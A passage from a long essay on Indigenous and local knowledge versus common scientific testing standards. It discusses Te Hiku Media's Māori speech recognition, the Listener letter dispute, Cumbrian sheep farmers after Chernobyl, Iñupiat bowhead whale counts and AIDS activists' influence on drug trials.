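Using public documents also raises questions of consent. Connected Minds' *Data as Relation* (2026) describes a workshop on the teachings of the Wabanaki, a group of peoples in eastern North America. The speakers stressed that information isn't free to use just because it's accessible. For example, a researcher in the 1990s may have published the location of a hunting site without asking the hunters, and a system that makes the report easier to search makes that mistake worse.

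### Two-Eyed Seeing and the Multiple Evidence Base

Most supporters of self-determination want to exchange knowledge with scientists, as long as this doesn't let scientists decide what counts as knowledge. Two models describe how this could work.

Albert Marshall, a Mi'kmaw elder from Nova Scotia, introduced Two-Eyed Seeing in 2004. He explained it in a 2012 paper with the elder Murdena Marshall and the biologist Cheryl Bartlett, who had worked with them on a university science programme for Mi'kmaw students. Two-Eyed Seeing means learning to see the strengths of Indigenous knowledge with one eye and the strengths of Western knowledge with the other, and to use both eyes together for everyone's benefit. Neither kind of knowledge has authority over the other, though people may rely more on Indigenous knowledge in some circumstances and more on Western science in others.

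The metaphor works well because two eyes give a sense of depth by seeing slightly different things. But the brain combines the two images automatically, while people who disagree about how many fish are left in a lake have to work to reconcile their views.

The Multiple Evidence Base, which the ecologist Maria Tengö and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a procedure for analysing evidence from different knowledge systems together. People from each system first agree on a question. Each group then gathers its own evidence and checks it by its own standards. Finally, the groups analyse the results together, looking for places where the results agree, fill each other's gaps or conflict. Tengö and colleagues wanted to replace the common practice in which scientists test local knowledge against their own data and keep the parts that fit.

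Suppose a lake's trout seem to be disappearing. Biologists set nets in the shallows every summer and find that the catch has halved. Indigenous fishers compare what different families have seen and conclude that the trout have moved into deeper water as the shallows have warmed. If the fishers' account had to match the netting data to be considered, it would be rejected. Together, the two findings suggest that the nets are in the wrong place and that the decline may be smaller than it looks.

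Suppose the biologists net the deep water and find hardly any trout. Under the procedure, both sides should treat the conflict as a reason to investigate further, but someone still has to set this year's catch limit. Anyone training an AI model to predict the stock would have the same problem, because training requires a stock figure for each year.

Critics object that a community's control over knowledge doesn't make that knowledge true. A people can have the right to control its account of the lake and still be wrong about the trout. This doesn't weaken the right to withhold knowledge, which never depended on the knowledge being correct. The Havasupai didn't need to win an argument about ancient migration to get their blood samples back. The objection is stronger when a community wants outsiders to act on what it knows. The fishers' own checks are some evidence, since other families could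 have contradicted them, but other people who depend on the lake can reasonably ask for evidence that they can assess too.

The rule that neither knowledge system should be used to judge the other therefore works best at the start, when it keeps people from rejecting evidence because its form is unfamiliar. It is much harder to follow once the two sides make different predictions about the same nets, and the fishers might well be the first to ask for a deep-water survey.

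### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia that belongs to five tribes in New Zealand's Far North. It went on air in December 1990, when the Māori language was recovering from more than a century of official attempts to replace it with English. One of its programmes interviewed elders who had grown up speaking Māori, mainly so that listeners could hear their language. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, 2022), the broadcaster's own account of its history, describes how elders and other native speakers met in 2013 and steered the broadcaster towards digital work. It also says that staff turned to AI because they had digitised thousands of hours of recordings and transcribing them by hand was taking too long.

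Te Hiku Media needed recordings with matching text to train a speech recogniser. In 2018 it launched a competition for people to record themselves speaking Māori through an app, according to The Spinoff. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that about 2,500 people contributed 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku Media attributes this response to the trust it had built over decades of looking after people's recordings. An outside company running the same competition would not have had that record.

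Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku Media's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also changed the type of neural network, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. Lee, writing for NVIDIA, which makes the software toolkit the team used, gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. The network has 120 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, while OpenAI's Whisper-large has 1,550 million.

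The team rejected one new model even though it had a lower error rate than the existing one. The existing model tended to lose text when one speaker took over from another, and the new version fixed much of this. But two or three language specialists read the transcripts as well as the score, and saw that the new version no longer transcribed a northern accent correctly. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

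The specialists noticed another new fault, in which the model confused the small words *ko* and *kua*. They were willing to release the model with this fault, because the sentences still made grammatical sense, but not with the first one. The word error rate doesn't distinguish between the two faults. Writing "haka mua" counts as two errors (one wrong word and one extra word), the same as confusing *ko* and *kua* twice.

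The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as an "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. The accent problem went away, and the error rate fell further.

Measuring the error rate separately for northern speakers would have revealed the fault, so a supporter of common standards could fairly count this as a success for testing. But someone still had to decide that failing those speakers was unacceptable even when the average improved. Te Hiku Media answers to the five tribes who speak with that accent, whereas a company serving all of New Zealand might have released the model.

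The team also made its own test set because it thought the standard one was poor. FLEURS, a widely used set of test recordings in many languages, uses sentences from Wikipedia translated by professionals. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues marked the Māori portion as they would a student's work. They found beginners' grammar, misplaced accents, and a description of heavy traffic that used a word for physical or emotional weight. There seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori badly. A model that transcribed real Māori perfectly could lose marks on this test.

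Their replacement test begins with four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. It also includes six younger speakers, New Zealand English, and recordings from community meetings where people switch between languages. Putting the elders first is a choice about what good Māori sounds like. Most people likely to use the system are second-language learners or younger native speakers, and some of them might have chosen differently. The test includes their voices too, so the team can at least check whether a model that works well for the elders works poorly for everyone else.

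Te Hiku Media therefore built the model, wrote the test and decided who could see the data. That arrangement can hide mistakes whoever is in charge, and people would worry if a large company did the same. The broadcaster has some safeguards. A senior language expert reviews every transcript, users can see when a transcription is wrong, and the team published the failure described above. Outsiders can also request access to the data, although Te Hiku Media decides each request by Māori custom. An independent check on a confidential test set would further reduce the concern without putting any recordings online.

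### The licence and the refusal to sell

Azin and colleagues note that Te Hiku Media turned down companies that offered to buy its recordings. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, treats it not as the recordings' owner but as a caretaker for the people who made them and their descendants. Any benefit from the data must go back to the source. Developers who want to use its language tools through their own software must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the agreement bars them from using the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build Māori text collections of their own. A New Zealand government lab has since made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

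Te Hiku Media has not released everything as open source for anyone to improve, although many programmers would have expected it to. The broadcaster argues that a free release mainly helps those with the money and computers to exploit it, and few Māori have them. This is a good argument against giving the recordings to large companies, but a weaker one for making a Māori teacher in another region ask before adapting the model. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges the general danger that knowledge withheld for fear of exploitation may also fail to reach people's own descendants. The broadcaster tries to avoid this by offering apps to the public, including one for practising pronunciation, while keeping control of the data behind them.

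Refusing to sell has not kept the Māori language out of commercial AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now write its standard form fluently. An IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Pam, 2026) attributes this to text and audio that companies scraped from Māori communities and academics without permission. This weakens one practical argument for local control, that outsiders can't build anything good without the community's help, but it doesn't weaken the argument from rights or the concern about dialects. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato, who is building a synthetic voice for one dialect, thinks much of the language's richness disappears when a system offers only a general form of Māori (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori led sovereign AI*, Te Ao Māori News, 2026).

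Te Hiku Media has moved on to Papa Reo, a platform meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build language tools, as Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes. It also has a government-funded project to bring Māori knowledge and climate research together. Its funding is less secure than its data. Papa Reo's grant covers seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, so it is close to its end. In March 2026 Te Māngai Pāho, the agency that funds Māori broadcasting, was considering cuts of 25 to 30%, which Te Ao Māori News' *Pressure mounts over proposed Māori media funding cuts as government defends position* (2026) described as a possible threat to the survival of tribal radio. New government money later offset part of the loss, but the agency still faces a reduction for 2026/27.

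Keegan's project has the same weakness. He is talking with three tribes about how they could become guardians of the finished voice, which he doesn't plan to release publicly. A longer copy of the Spectrum article, Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), reports that a Wellington company has donated the hosting and computing power to run the voice for one year. Someone will have to pay for the servers after that.

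## The case for one common standard of testing

People who hold the common-standard view think a claim can come from anywhere, as long as somebody tests it. The malaria drug artemisinin is an example. In 1969 the Chinese government put the pharmacologist Tu Youyou in charge of a search for malaria treatments in traditional medicine. Tu's team went through more than 2,000 traditional preparations and tried over 380 herbal extracts on infected mice. An extract of sweet wormwood looked promising, then failed when they repeated the experiment. Tu went back to a handbook by the fourth-century physician Ge Hong, who told readers to soak the plant in water, wring out the juice and drink it. He didn't mention boiling, so Tu suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient. She made a new extract at a low temperature, and it cleared the parasites from the mice.

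Tu tells this story in *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* (2011). Ge Hong gave her the idea she needed, but she still had to find out whether it worked, which she couldn't do by reading him more closely. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these two stages the context of discovery and the context of justification. Anyone who accepts or rejects a claim purely because of its origin confuses the two.

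The source of a claim can still be evidence for it. If a fisher has been right about the cod for twenty years, her next report deserves more belief than a stranger's, even before anyone checks it. On the common-standard view, this is because her record amounts to twenty years of tests, and a marine biologist with the same record would deserve the same belief.

Local people can give the builder of an AI system hypotheses, labels and features, which are the inputs a model uses. Suppose residents say that an underpass gets frightening once the pubs shut. The builder can add closing times to the model's inputs and check whether the model gets better at predicting ratings it wasn't trained on. If it does, the builder keeps the input, whoever suggested it. Labels, such as residents' ratings, are harder to check this way because builders score the model against them, but a builder can at least check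 whether the ratings predict which routes people take.

### What a trial can settle

Technical validation is most convincing in a large randomised trial. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

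Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The extra detection didn't bring more false alarms, as about 1.5% of the women without cancer got one in each group.

Interval cancers were the main outcome, because they are the ones screening missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a reduction of 12%. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI arrangement met that standard, though the reduction could be due to chance.

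No one could have learned this from experience. A woman whose cancer was found in the AI group can't know whether two radiologists working without AI would have found it. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour doesn't find out that day, and the patient may come back a year later to a different doctor. The difference in interval cancers was only about one woman in 5,000, far too small for anyone to notice at work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that even among the first 80,033 women, the difference in cancers detected (6.1 per thousand against 5.1) fell just short of statistical significance. Radiologists who loved the software would have been as badly placed as those who hated it to say whether it worked. Random assignment gets round this problem because only chance separated the two groups at the start, so a difference too large for chance must come from how the radiologists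 read the scans.

One good trial doesn't validate a different system in a different country. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 old mammograms, the system found 54% of the cancers, against 44% for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the scans differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the score at which it flagged a scan. In the old mammograms, they found no systematic differences between demographic groups. Such checks require counting results across many women, because a patient from a minority can't tell from her own scan whether the software misses more cancers in women like her.

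Tests can also protect people from a treatment they are fighting to get. In the 1990s many American women with breast cancer wanted very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Their doctors believed in it, the early results looked good, and some women sued their insurers to make them pay for it. Tens of thousands had the treatment, and it killed some of them. Because patients could easily get it outside a trial, the trials took years to enrol enough people. When the main results came out in 1999, nearly all showed no improvement in survival, and the clear exception, from South Africa, turned out to be fraudulent. Richard Rettig and colleagues describe this history in *False Hope* (2007). These women were the people most affected and had organised well enough to be heard, but listening to them more carefully would have sent more of them for transplants.

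A fixed test also helps people with little power by letting them catch officials who break its rules. The Flint residents would have had much more trouble discrediting the state's report without an agreed limit for lead and an agreed way of counting samples.

### Agrawal on the dividing line

The political scientist Arun Agrawal (1995) argued in *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* that no one has managed to say what fundamentally distinguishes Indigenous knowledge from science. He was criticizing development experts who admired Indigenous knowledge and wanted to collect it. If the two were fundamentally different, each might need its own tests.

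Some writers who distinguish Indigenous knowledge from science said that Indigenous knowledge is practical while science is abstract. Agrawal answered that Hanunoo farmers in the Philippines classify plants elaborately, and that science touches almost every part of daily life in the West. Others thought the difference was one of method, with science open to new ideas and Indigenous knowledge closed to them. But philosophers have repeatedly failed to find a rule that separates science from everything else, and villagers' reactions to new techniques range from proud refusal to admiration, much as scientists' do. A third group held that only Indigenous knowledge is tied to its setting. Agrawal pointed to the many Western development schemes that failed because they ignored local conditions, which suggests that those schemes were also tied to a setting, different from the one where they were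 applied.

He also thought the two categories were too mixed to be useful. Azande beliefs about witchcraft have little in common with the way Raika shepherds in western India make decisions, yet both count as Indigenous knowledge. Peoples on either side of the supposed divide have also been learning from each other since at least the fifteenth century.

Some cases are clear even without a sharp border. Most people can tell a randomised trial from a creation story without being able to say exactly where science ends. Still, Agrawal's argument makes it equally hard to exempt a claim from testing or to distrust it just because it is Indigenous, so people have to consider claims one at a time.

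Agrawal rejected the idea of separate kinds of knowledge, but his argument only partly supports a common standard. He wrote that ideas must go through "a process of validation by a community of peers", but he didn't say that everyone has the same peers, and the guests at a Gitxsan feast might qualify. He complained that even admirers of Indigenous practices wanted scientists to approve them first. He also thought that the experts' plan to store Indigenous knowledge in international archives would create "a mausoleum for knowledge" that mainly served people rich enough to use it. He concluded that the people who hold the knowledge should decide how to keep it and who may use it.

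### Widdowson and Howard

The Canadian writers Frances Widdowson and Albert Howard are far more hostile. In the 1990s the Canadian government told a panel assessing a diamond mine in the Northwest Territories to consider traditional knowledge on equal terms with science. Howard and Widdowson objected in a 1996 article, *Traditional Knowledge Threatens Environmental Assessment*. They complained that nobody had specified what this knowledge was, and that it mixed observations of animals with spiritual beliefs that no evidence could count against. They argued that if only its holders may judge it, nobody can criticise it. Their book *Disrobing the Aboriginal Industry* (2008) adds that lawyers and consultants make a living from such requirements and have little reason to question them.

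A panel that has to predict what a mine will do to caribou needs to know what is being claimed and how to tell if it is false. But a spiritual explanation doesn't make an observation untestable. Suppose a hunter says that the caribou have left a valley because people there treated them with disrespect. A biologist can check whether the caribou have left, and the panel can use the answer without deciding why they left. Rejecting the whole report because of the hunter's religion would mean judging a claim by its origin, which a supporter of common standards shouldn't do.

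Widdowson and Howard also rank societies by stage of development and place traditional Aboriginal cultures at an early one. The case for common tests doesn't depend on this ranking and is stronger without it, because someone who has already decided that a whole people's knowledge belongs to an earlier stage has little reason to check their claims in the field.

### The Listener letter

A similar argument divided New Zealand's universities in 2021. A government working group was revising the curriculum for schools that teach in the Māori language. It wanted mātauranga Māori, which is Māori knowledge and the values and worldview that go with it, to have parity with other bodies of knowledge. It also proposed a course in which pupils would discuss how people had used science to justify colonisation.

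Seven professors at the University of Auckland objected to treating Indigenous knowledge as equivalent to science in the *New Zealand Listener*, a current affairs magazine. *In defence of science* (Clements, Cooper et al., 2021) argues that science is universal, with roots in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and the medieval Islamic world, so it is wrong to teach that it is a European invention. The professors accepted that Indigenous knowledge is critical for preserving culture and has key roles in policy, but wrote that as a way of discovering universal truths it "falls far short of what we can define as science itself". They thought that treating it as equivalent would patronise and fail Indigenous people, and that it would be better to make sure everyone can take part in science.

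RNZ's *University academics' claim mātauranga Māori 'not science' sparks controversy* (2021) collected the replies. Ocean Mercier, who studies how mātauranga and science relate, traced any mistrust of science to research that had harmed Indigenous peoples, minorities and women. The Havasupai case is one example. A group of academics including Shaun Hendy and Siouxsie Wiles answered that science had long excluded Indigenous people while using them as subjects. The professors stood by their letter and added that mātauranga, like all scientific claims, needed "full critical scrutiny" if it was to enter education at every level.

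That demand is reasonable for anything a school teaches as fact about the natural world. But the professors didn't name any Māori claim that a science class would teach and that had failed a test. They also didn't mention that they were quoting from a proposed course in the history and philosophy of science, where the uses of science under colonial rule are an ordinary topic.

Their opponents were careless too. The Royal Society Te Apārangi, the national academy, denounced the letter within days and later received complaints against the signatories who were its fellows. It dropped the proceedings in March 2022. Less than a week later, the philosopher Robert Nola and the medical scientist Garth Cooper resigned from the society, according to Times Higher Education's *New Zealand professors in Māori science row quit Royal Society* (2022). AgScience's *The Listener letter* reports that seventy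 academics sent the society a motion of no confidence over its handling of the affair. In the society's *He Pānui Statement* (2022), its president expressed regret for attributing to the professors the view that mātauranga "is not a valid truth", which they had never written.

Black and Tylianakis (2024) later took a middle position in *Science*. They agree that Indigenous knowledge isn't science but deny that this makes it less worth learning, since schools already teach philosophy and art without ranking them against chemistry. They also object that critics apply a double standard to mistakes. Critics credit scientists for abandoning phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, but still hold the extinction of the moa, a giant bird that Māori hunted out in the fifteenth century, against Māori knowledge. This complaint is fair, and supporters of common standards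 should accept it, because a common standard has to make the same allowance for learning from errors in both cases.

The curriculum changed again after the 2023 election. According to Cleaver (2026), in *Appendices to brief of evidence of Pauline Cleaver*, a draft from before the election included among the big ideas of school science that mātauranga gives valuable insights about the natural world. The new government's draft gave mātauranga a smaller place, but it asked 14-year-olds to observe the environmental signs that Māori use, such as when certain plants flower, and explain why these can predict other changes. This exercise treats Māori knowledge as a source of claims that pupils can check, without anyone having to decide whether it is science.

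The government released its final science curriculum in August 2026. A month later the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown, found that the government had broken treaty principles by sidelining a separate framework that Māori educators had written for Māori-language schools. *What happened to the uniquely Indigenous Māori curriculum?* (Moss, 2026) quotes the Tribunal describing the government's approach as "more like an experiment grounded in ideology than one based on evidence". Moss, who advises a teachers' union and testified at the inquiry, sees the change as a loss of Māori authority over Māori education. But a supporter of common standards could make the same criticism as the Tribunal, because it is about whether the government has evidence that its own method works.

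### Experts without credentials

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed a more accommodating version of the common-standard view in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Since the 1970s, their colleagues had shown that official experts often claim authority on matters they know little about. This was a good reason to let more people into technical decisions, but it didn't show where to stop. Collins and Evans proposed to let in anyone with relevant experience, with or without a degree. They disliked the phrase "lay expert", because someone who knows the subject isn't a layperson. One of their main examples was a group of Cumbrian sheep farmers whom the sociologist Brian Wynne had studied.

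Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but has spent enough time with people who do to discuss it as they would. Collins later tested the idea on himself. After decades of studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, he and one of the physicists each answered seven questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were his. Seven couldn't decide, and two took Collins for the physicist. The test was small, but a builder could use something like it to find out whether a consultant who claims to speak for nurses knows what nurses know.

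Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how American AIDS activists in the 1980s learned enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers in the researchers' own terms. The activists also knew better than the researchers how desperate patients behave in a trial. Some patients shared their pills with people in the comparison group or hid the other drugs they were taking, and either could ruin the results. The activists pressed for rules that patients would be willing to follow, so their experience helped make the trials worth running but did not replace them.

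Wynne and the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff both criticised the theory in 2003. In *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, Wynne argued that Collins and Evans start too late, after someone has decided what question to ask. With genetically modified crops, for instance, officials asked whether the food was safe to eat, while many objectors wanted to know who would own the seed and who would answer for mistakes. A panel chosen for its knowledge of toxicology will never address those questions, however many farmers it includes. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff added that societies decide politically what counts as a technical matter, and that citizens take part to hold experts to account as well as to inform them.

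In their 2003 reply, *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys*, Collins and Evans separate the political phase of a decision, in which every citizen has a say, from the technical phase, in which only people with relevant expertise do. Choosing the question belongs to the political phase. But once people have agreed to ask whether a food is poisonous, some know much more about the answer than others.

This is a good reply when the two phases can be kept apart, but often they can't. The 20% limit in the Swedish trial was both a statistical choice and a judgement about how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for less work for radiologists. It meant that the researchers set out to rule out only increases of more than about 35 interval cancers per 100,000 women. A patient has as much right to an opinion on that limit as a statistician. Collins and Evans could answer that the public should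 settle such limits before a trial begins. That is sensible, but someone would need to point out that a choice is being made.

Giving up the distinction altogether would be worse. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, began to question the safety of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. He also wanted to widen the question from a virus to poverty. He was right that poverty makes people ill, but that had no bearing on whether the drugs worked, and the government held them back. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delays led to more than 330,000 deaths. The Treatment Action Campaign, many of whose members had HIV, took the government to court over a similar drug, nevirapine. It relied on clinical trial results and won the case in 2002.

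## When local knowledge corrected scientific measurement, and when it failed

People who disagree about who should control an AI system can still first ask the factual question of whether local people have accurate information that experts lack. Several older disputes outside AI help answer it, because enough time has passed to show who was right.

### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In the spring of 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists said there would be no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but Britain did not lift the last of its controls until 2012.

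Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), traces the bad forecast to a mistake about soil. The scientists based their model on alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. On clay, sheep eat contaminated grass once, and the grass grows back clean. But the Cumbrian hills have acid peat soil, where caesium stays mobile, so roots draw it back into the grass and the sheep eat it again.

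The farmers didn't know this either. Researchers found the mistake over the next two years while investigating why the contamination had not fallen. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known and had warned the government, but that its advisers, who thought mainly in terms of physics, ignored them. If so, the knowledge missing from the forecast was scientific, and the government could have got it from other scientists.

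Scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the grass, so they fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite. Farmers told them the sheep were used to roaming open hillside and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but hill farms have very little of it, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days".

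None of this was written down. Farmers learned it from older farmers and saw the results every year in the condition of their flocks. Wynne relies heavily on interviews with the farmers and gives no figures for the fenced sheep, but the scientists' decision to abandon the experiment is good evidence that the farmers were right.

Their record on the source of the caesium is more mixed. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had concealed how serious it was. Scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in the older material from Sellafield, because caesium-134 decays faster. For at least a year they told public meetings that this ruled out Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half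 the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Farmers who blamed Sellafield for all the caesium were wrong, and so were the scientists who ruled it out as a source. These farmers blamed Sellafield mainly because the authorities had misled them before. That was a good reason to doubt what officials said about Sellafield, but it wasn't evidence of where the caesium came from.

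Wynne was more interested in why the farmers stopped trusting the scientists than in judging which side was right. Wynne (2008) complains that several critics, including Collins and Evans, have misread his work.

### Counting bowhead whales

In June 1977 the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, banned Alaska's Iñupiat from hunting bowhead whales because it thought very few were left. NiCHE's *Bowhead Whaling Bans, Environmental Activism, and Adaptation Among Iñupiat Peoples in Alaska* gives the estimate behind the ban as 1,000 to 1,600, based on sightings from 1976, while North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* puts it below 1,000. Hunters struck 111 whales in 1977, which would be more than 8% of a population of 1,300. They lost most of the whales they struck that spring.

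Each spring, scientists stood on the edge of the ice near Point Barrow and counted bowhead whales swimming north along cracks of open water called leads. When a lead froze over, the scientists assumed the migration had stopped, because whales have to breathe. Harry Brower Sr., a senior whaling captain, told them they were wrong: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting." He said many were passing through the ice farther out, where nobody on the edge could see them.

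The whalers had watched bowheads break through ice to breathe, and they listened for approaching whales by putting one end of a paddle in the water and an ear to the other. Craig George, a biologist who worked with them for decades, says in Anchorage Daily News' *Sharing traditional knowledge, Inupiat hunters advance whale science* (2022) that hunters compare what they have seen until they agree on a statement, and revise their theories as they see more. But according to NiCHE, scientists dismissed the claim because the whalers lacked the scientific knowledge to support it. The objection was strange because a biologist had seen a bowhead break ice 23 centimetres thick in the early 1960s.

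The whalers formed their own commission, which sponsored a counting camp in 1978 and set up a scientific committee in 1980. The local government, the North Slope Borough, took over the census two years later. Researchers put microphones in the water to listen for whales they couldn't see.

*Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) reports that during 31 hours in May 1984, when ice covered nearly all the water, microphones picked up at least 139 different whales, while observers saw three. The following spring the lead, the channel of open water in the ice, froze over again, and for four days the team combined sightings with the positions of calling whales. They estimated that 665 whales had passed, of which observers saw 117. The whales were using the tops of their heads to push up through ice 14 to 18 centimetres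 thick. Observers sometimes heard a whale breathing a few hundred metres away but never saw it.

Ice also explains why the raw counts varied so much. Observers saw 669 whales in the 1984 season and 1,888 in 1986, a larger increase than any whale population could produce in two years.

The corrected estimates were much higher than the one behind the ban. The first full census, in 1978, had already suggested a higher number. *A Special Report to the International Whaling Commission* (1978), from NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, gave a provisional figure of 2,264, not yet corrected for whales under the ice. The current estimate for 1978 is 4,765. The table shows the main later estimates, from NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024).

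| Year | Estimated whales | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 4,765 | Count from the ice |
| 1985 | 5,762 | Count from the ice |
| 1988 | 6,928 | Count from the ice |
| 1993 | 8,167 | Count from the ice |
| 2001 | 10,545 | Count from the ice |
| 2004 | 12,631 | Aerial photographs |
| 2011 | 16,820 | Count from the ice |
| 2019 | 14,025 | Count from the ice |
| 2019 | 17,175 | Aerial survey |

The individual figures are uncertain. The 1978 estimate has a standard error of about 30%, and unusual ice probably made the 2019 count from the ice too low.

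Population growth explains only part of the difference between the 1977 estimate and the 2011 count. The bowhead population had been growing by about 3.7% a year, but it would have had to grow by about 7% a year to get from 1,600 in 1977 to 16,820 in 2011. NOAA Fisheries takes 4% as the theoretical maximum for whales and dolphins. Even at that rate, the 2011 figure implies that there were already about 4,400 bowheads in 1977.

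The whalers were right that the scientists were missing large numbers of whales, and about where those whales were. They didn't have their own population estimate, and producing one took microphones and a lot of statistics. The North Slope Borough had an interest in the answer, and its *Ice-Based Census* calls keeping the hunting quota one of the borough's main goals. However, the Whaling Commission accepted the corrections, and surveys that identified individual whales from aerial photographs gave comparable results.

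The same whalers were right about the whales' sense of smell. They put out fires in camp so that fumes wouldn't reach the water. Scientists at the time thought bowheads couldn't smell. The anatomist Hans Thewissen later opened a skull and found the parts of the brain that process smells, each the size of a small finger.

Some local leaders at Barrow seem to have been wrong about the *ingutuk*, a small, fat whale. In May 1978, crews there went one whale over their quota, and these leaders said the extra whale didn't count because two of the whales were ingutuks, not bowheads. The American commissioner accepted that this was an honest disagreement. In 1980, Howard Braham and colleagues concluded in *Ingutuk* that these animals are bowheads with a different build. A hunter can see that a whale is short and fat, but can't tell from its appearance whether it belongs to a separate species.

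### What AIDS patients knew about trials

The American AIDS activists who learned virology in the 1980s also understood why patients broke the rules of drug trials. Researchers wanted "clean" data from similar patients who took nothing except the drug in the trial. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how these rules could make the data less clean. Terry Sutton, an activist with an infection that threatened his sight, couldn't join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials.

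Activists knew this because many of them were patients, and the rest had friends who were. Some activists also ran "buyers' clubs" that imported unproven drugs, so they knew how determined patients were. A patient who took these drugs during a trial had good reason to hide it from a researcher who could expel him.

When patients in a trial share their pills with the comparison group, the drug can look less effective than it is. Suppose a drug would cut deaths during a trial from 20% to 10%, but 30% of the comparison group secretly take it. Deaths in that group fall to 17%. The apparent benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, and the researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it.

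Part of the activists' argument came from within medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which allow the messiness of ordinary medical practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, passed the distinction on to his readers. The activists could then show that what they knew about patients supported one side of a debate doctors were already having.

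Working with sympathetic statisticians and doctors, they won broader entry rules for trials, a wider range of patients and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the conflicts over AIDS drugs with fundamentally transforming how the US Food and Drug Administration operates.

But this case is less well confirmed than the other two. Researchers' willingness to change the rules shows that they found the activists convincing, but doesn't show that the new trials gave more accurate answers. Epstein doesn't compare the results of trials run under the old and new rules. Some leading activists later moved back towards the stricter kind of trial because they wanted firmer evidence, as hopes of a quick cure had faded and people disagreed about how much the existing drugs helped.

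The Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France tested whether people with HIV who had no symptoms should start AZT at once or wait until they fell ill. Its main results, published in 1994, showed no survival benefit over three years from starting early. Individual patients couldn't have learned this from their own experience, just as one woman's mammogram couldn't show whether AI-supported screening works.

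The activists may also have known how only some patients behaved. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, but trials also needed women and people who injected drugs. One activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

### Farmers' rain forecasts

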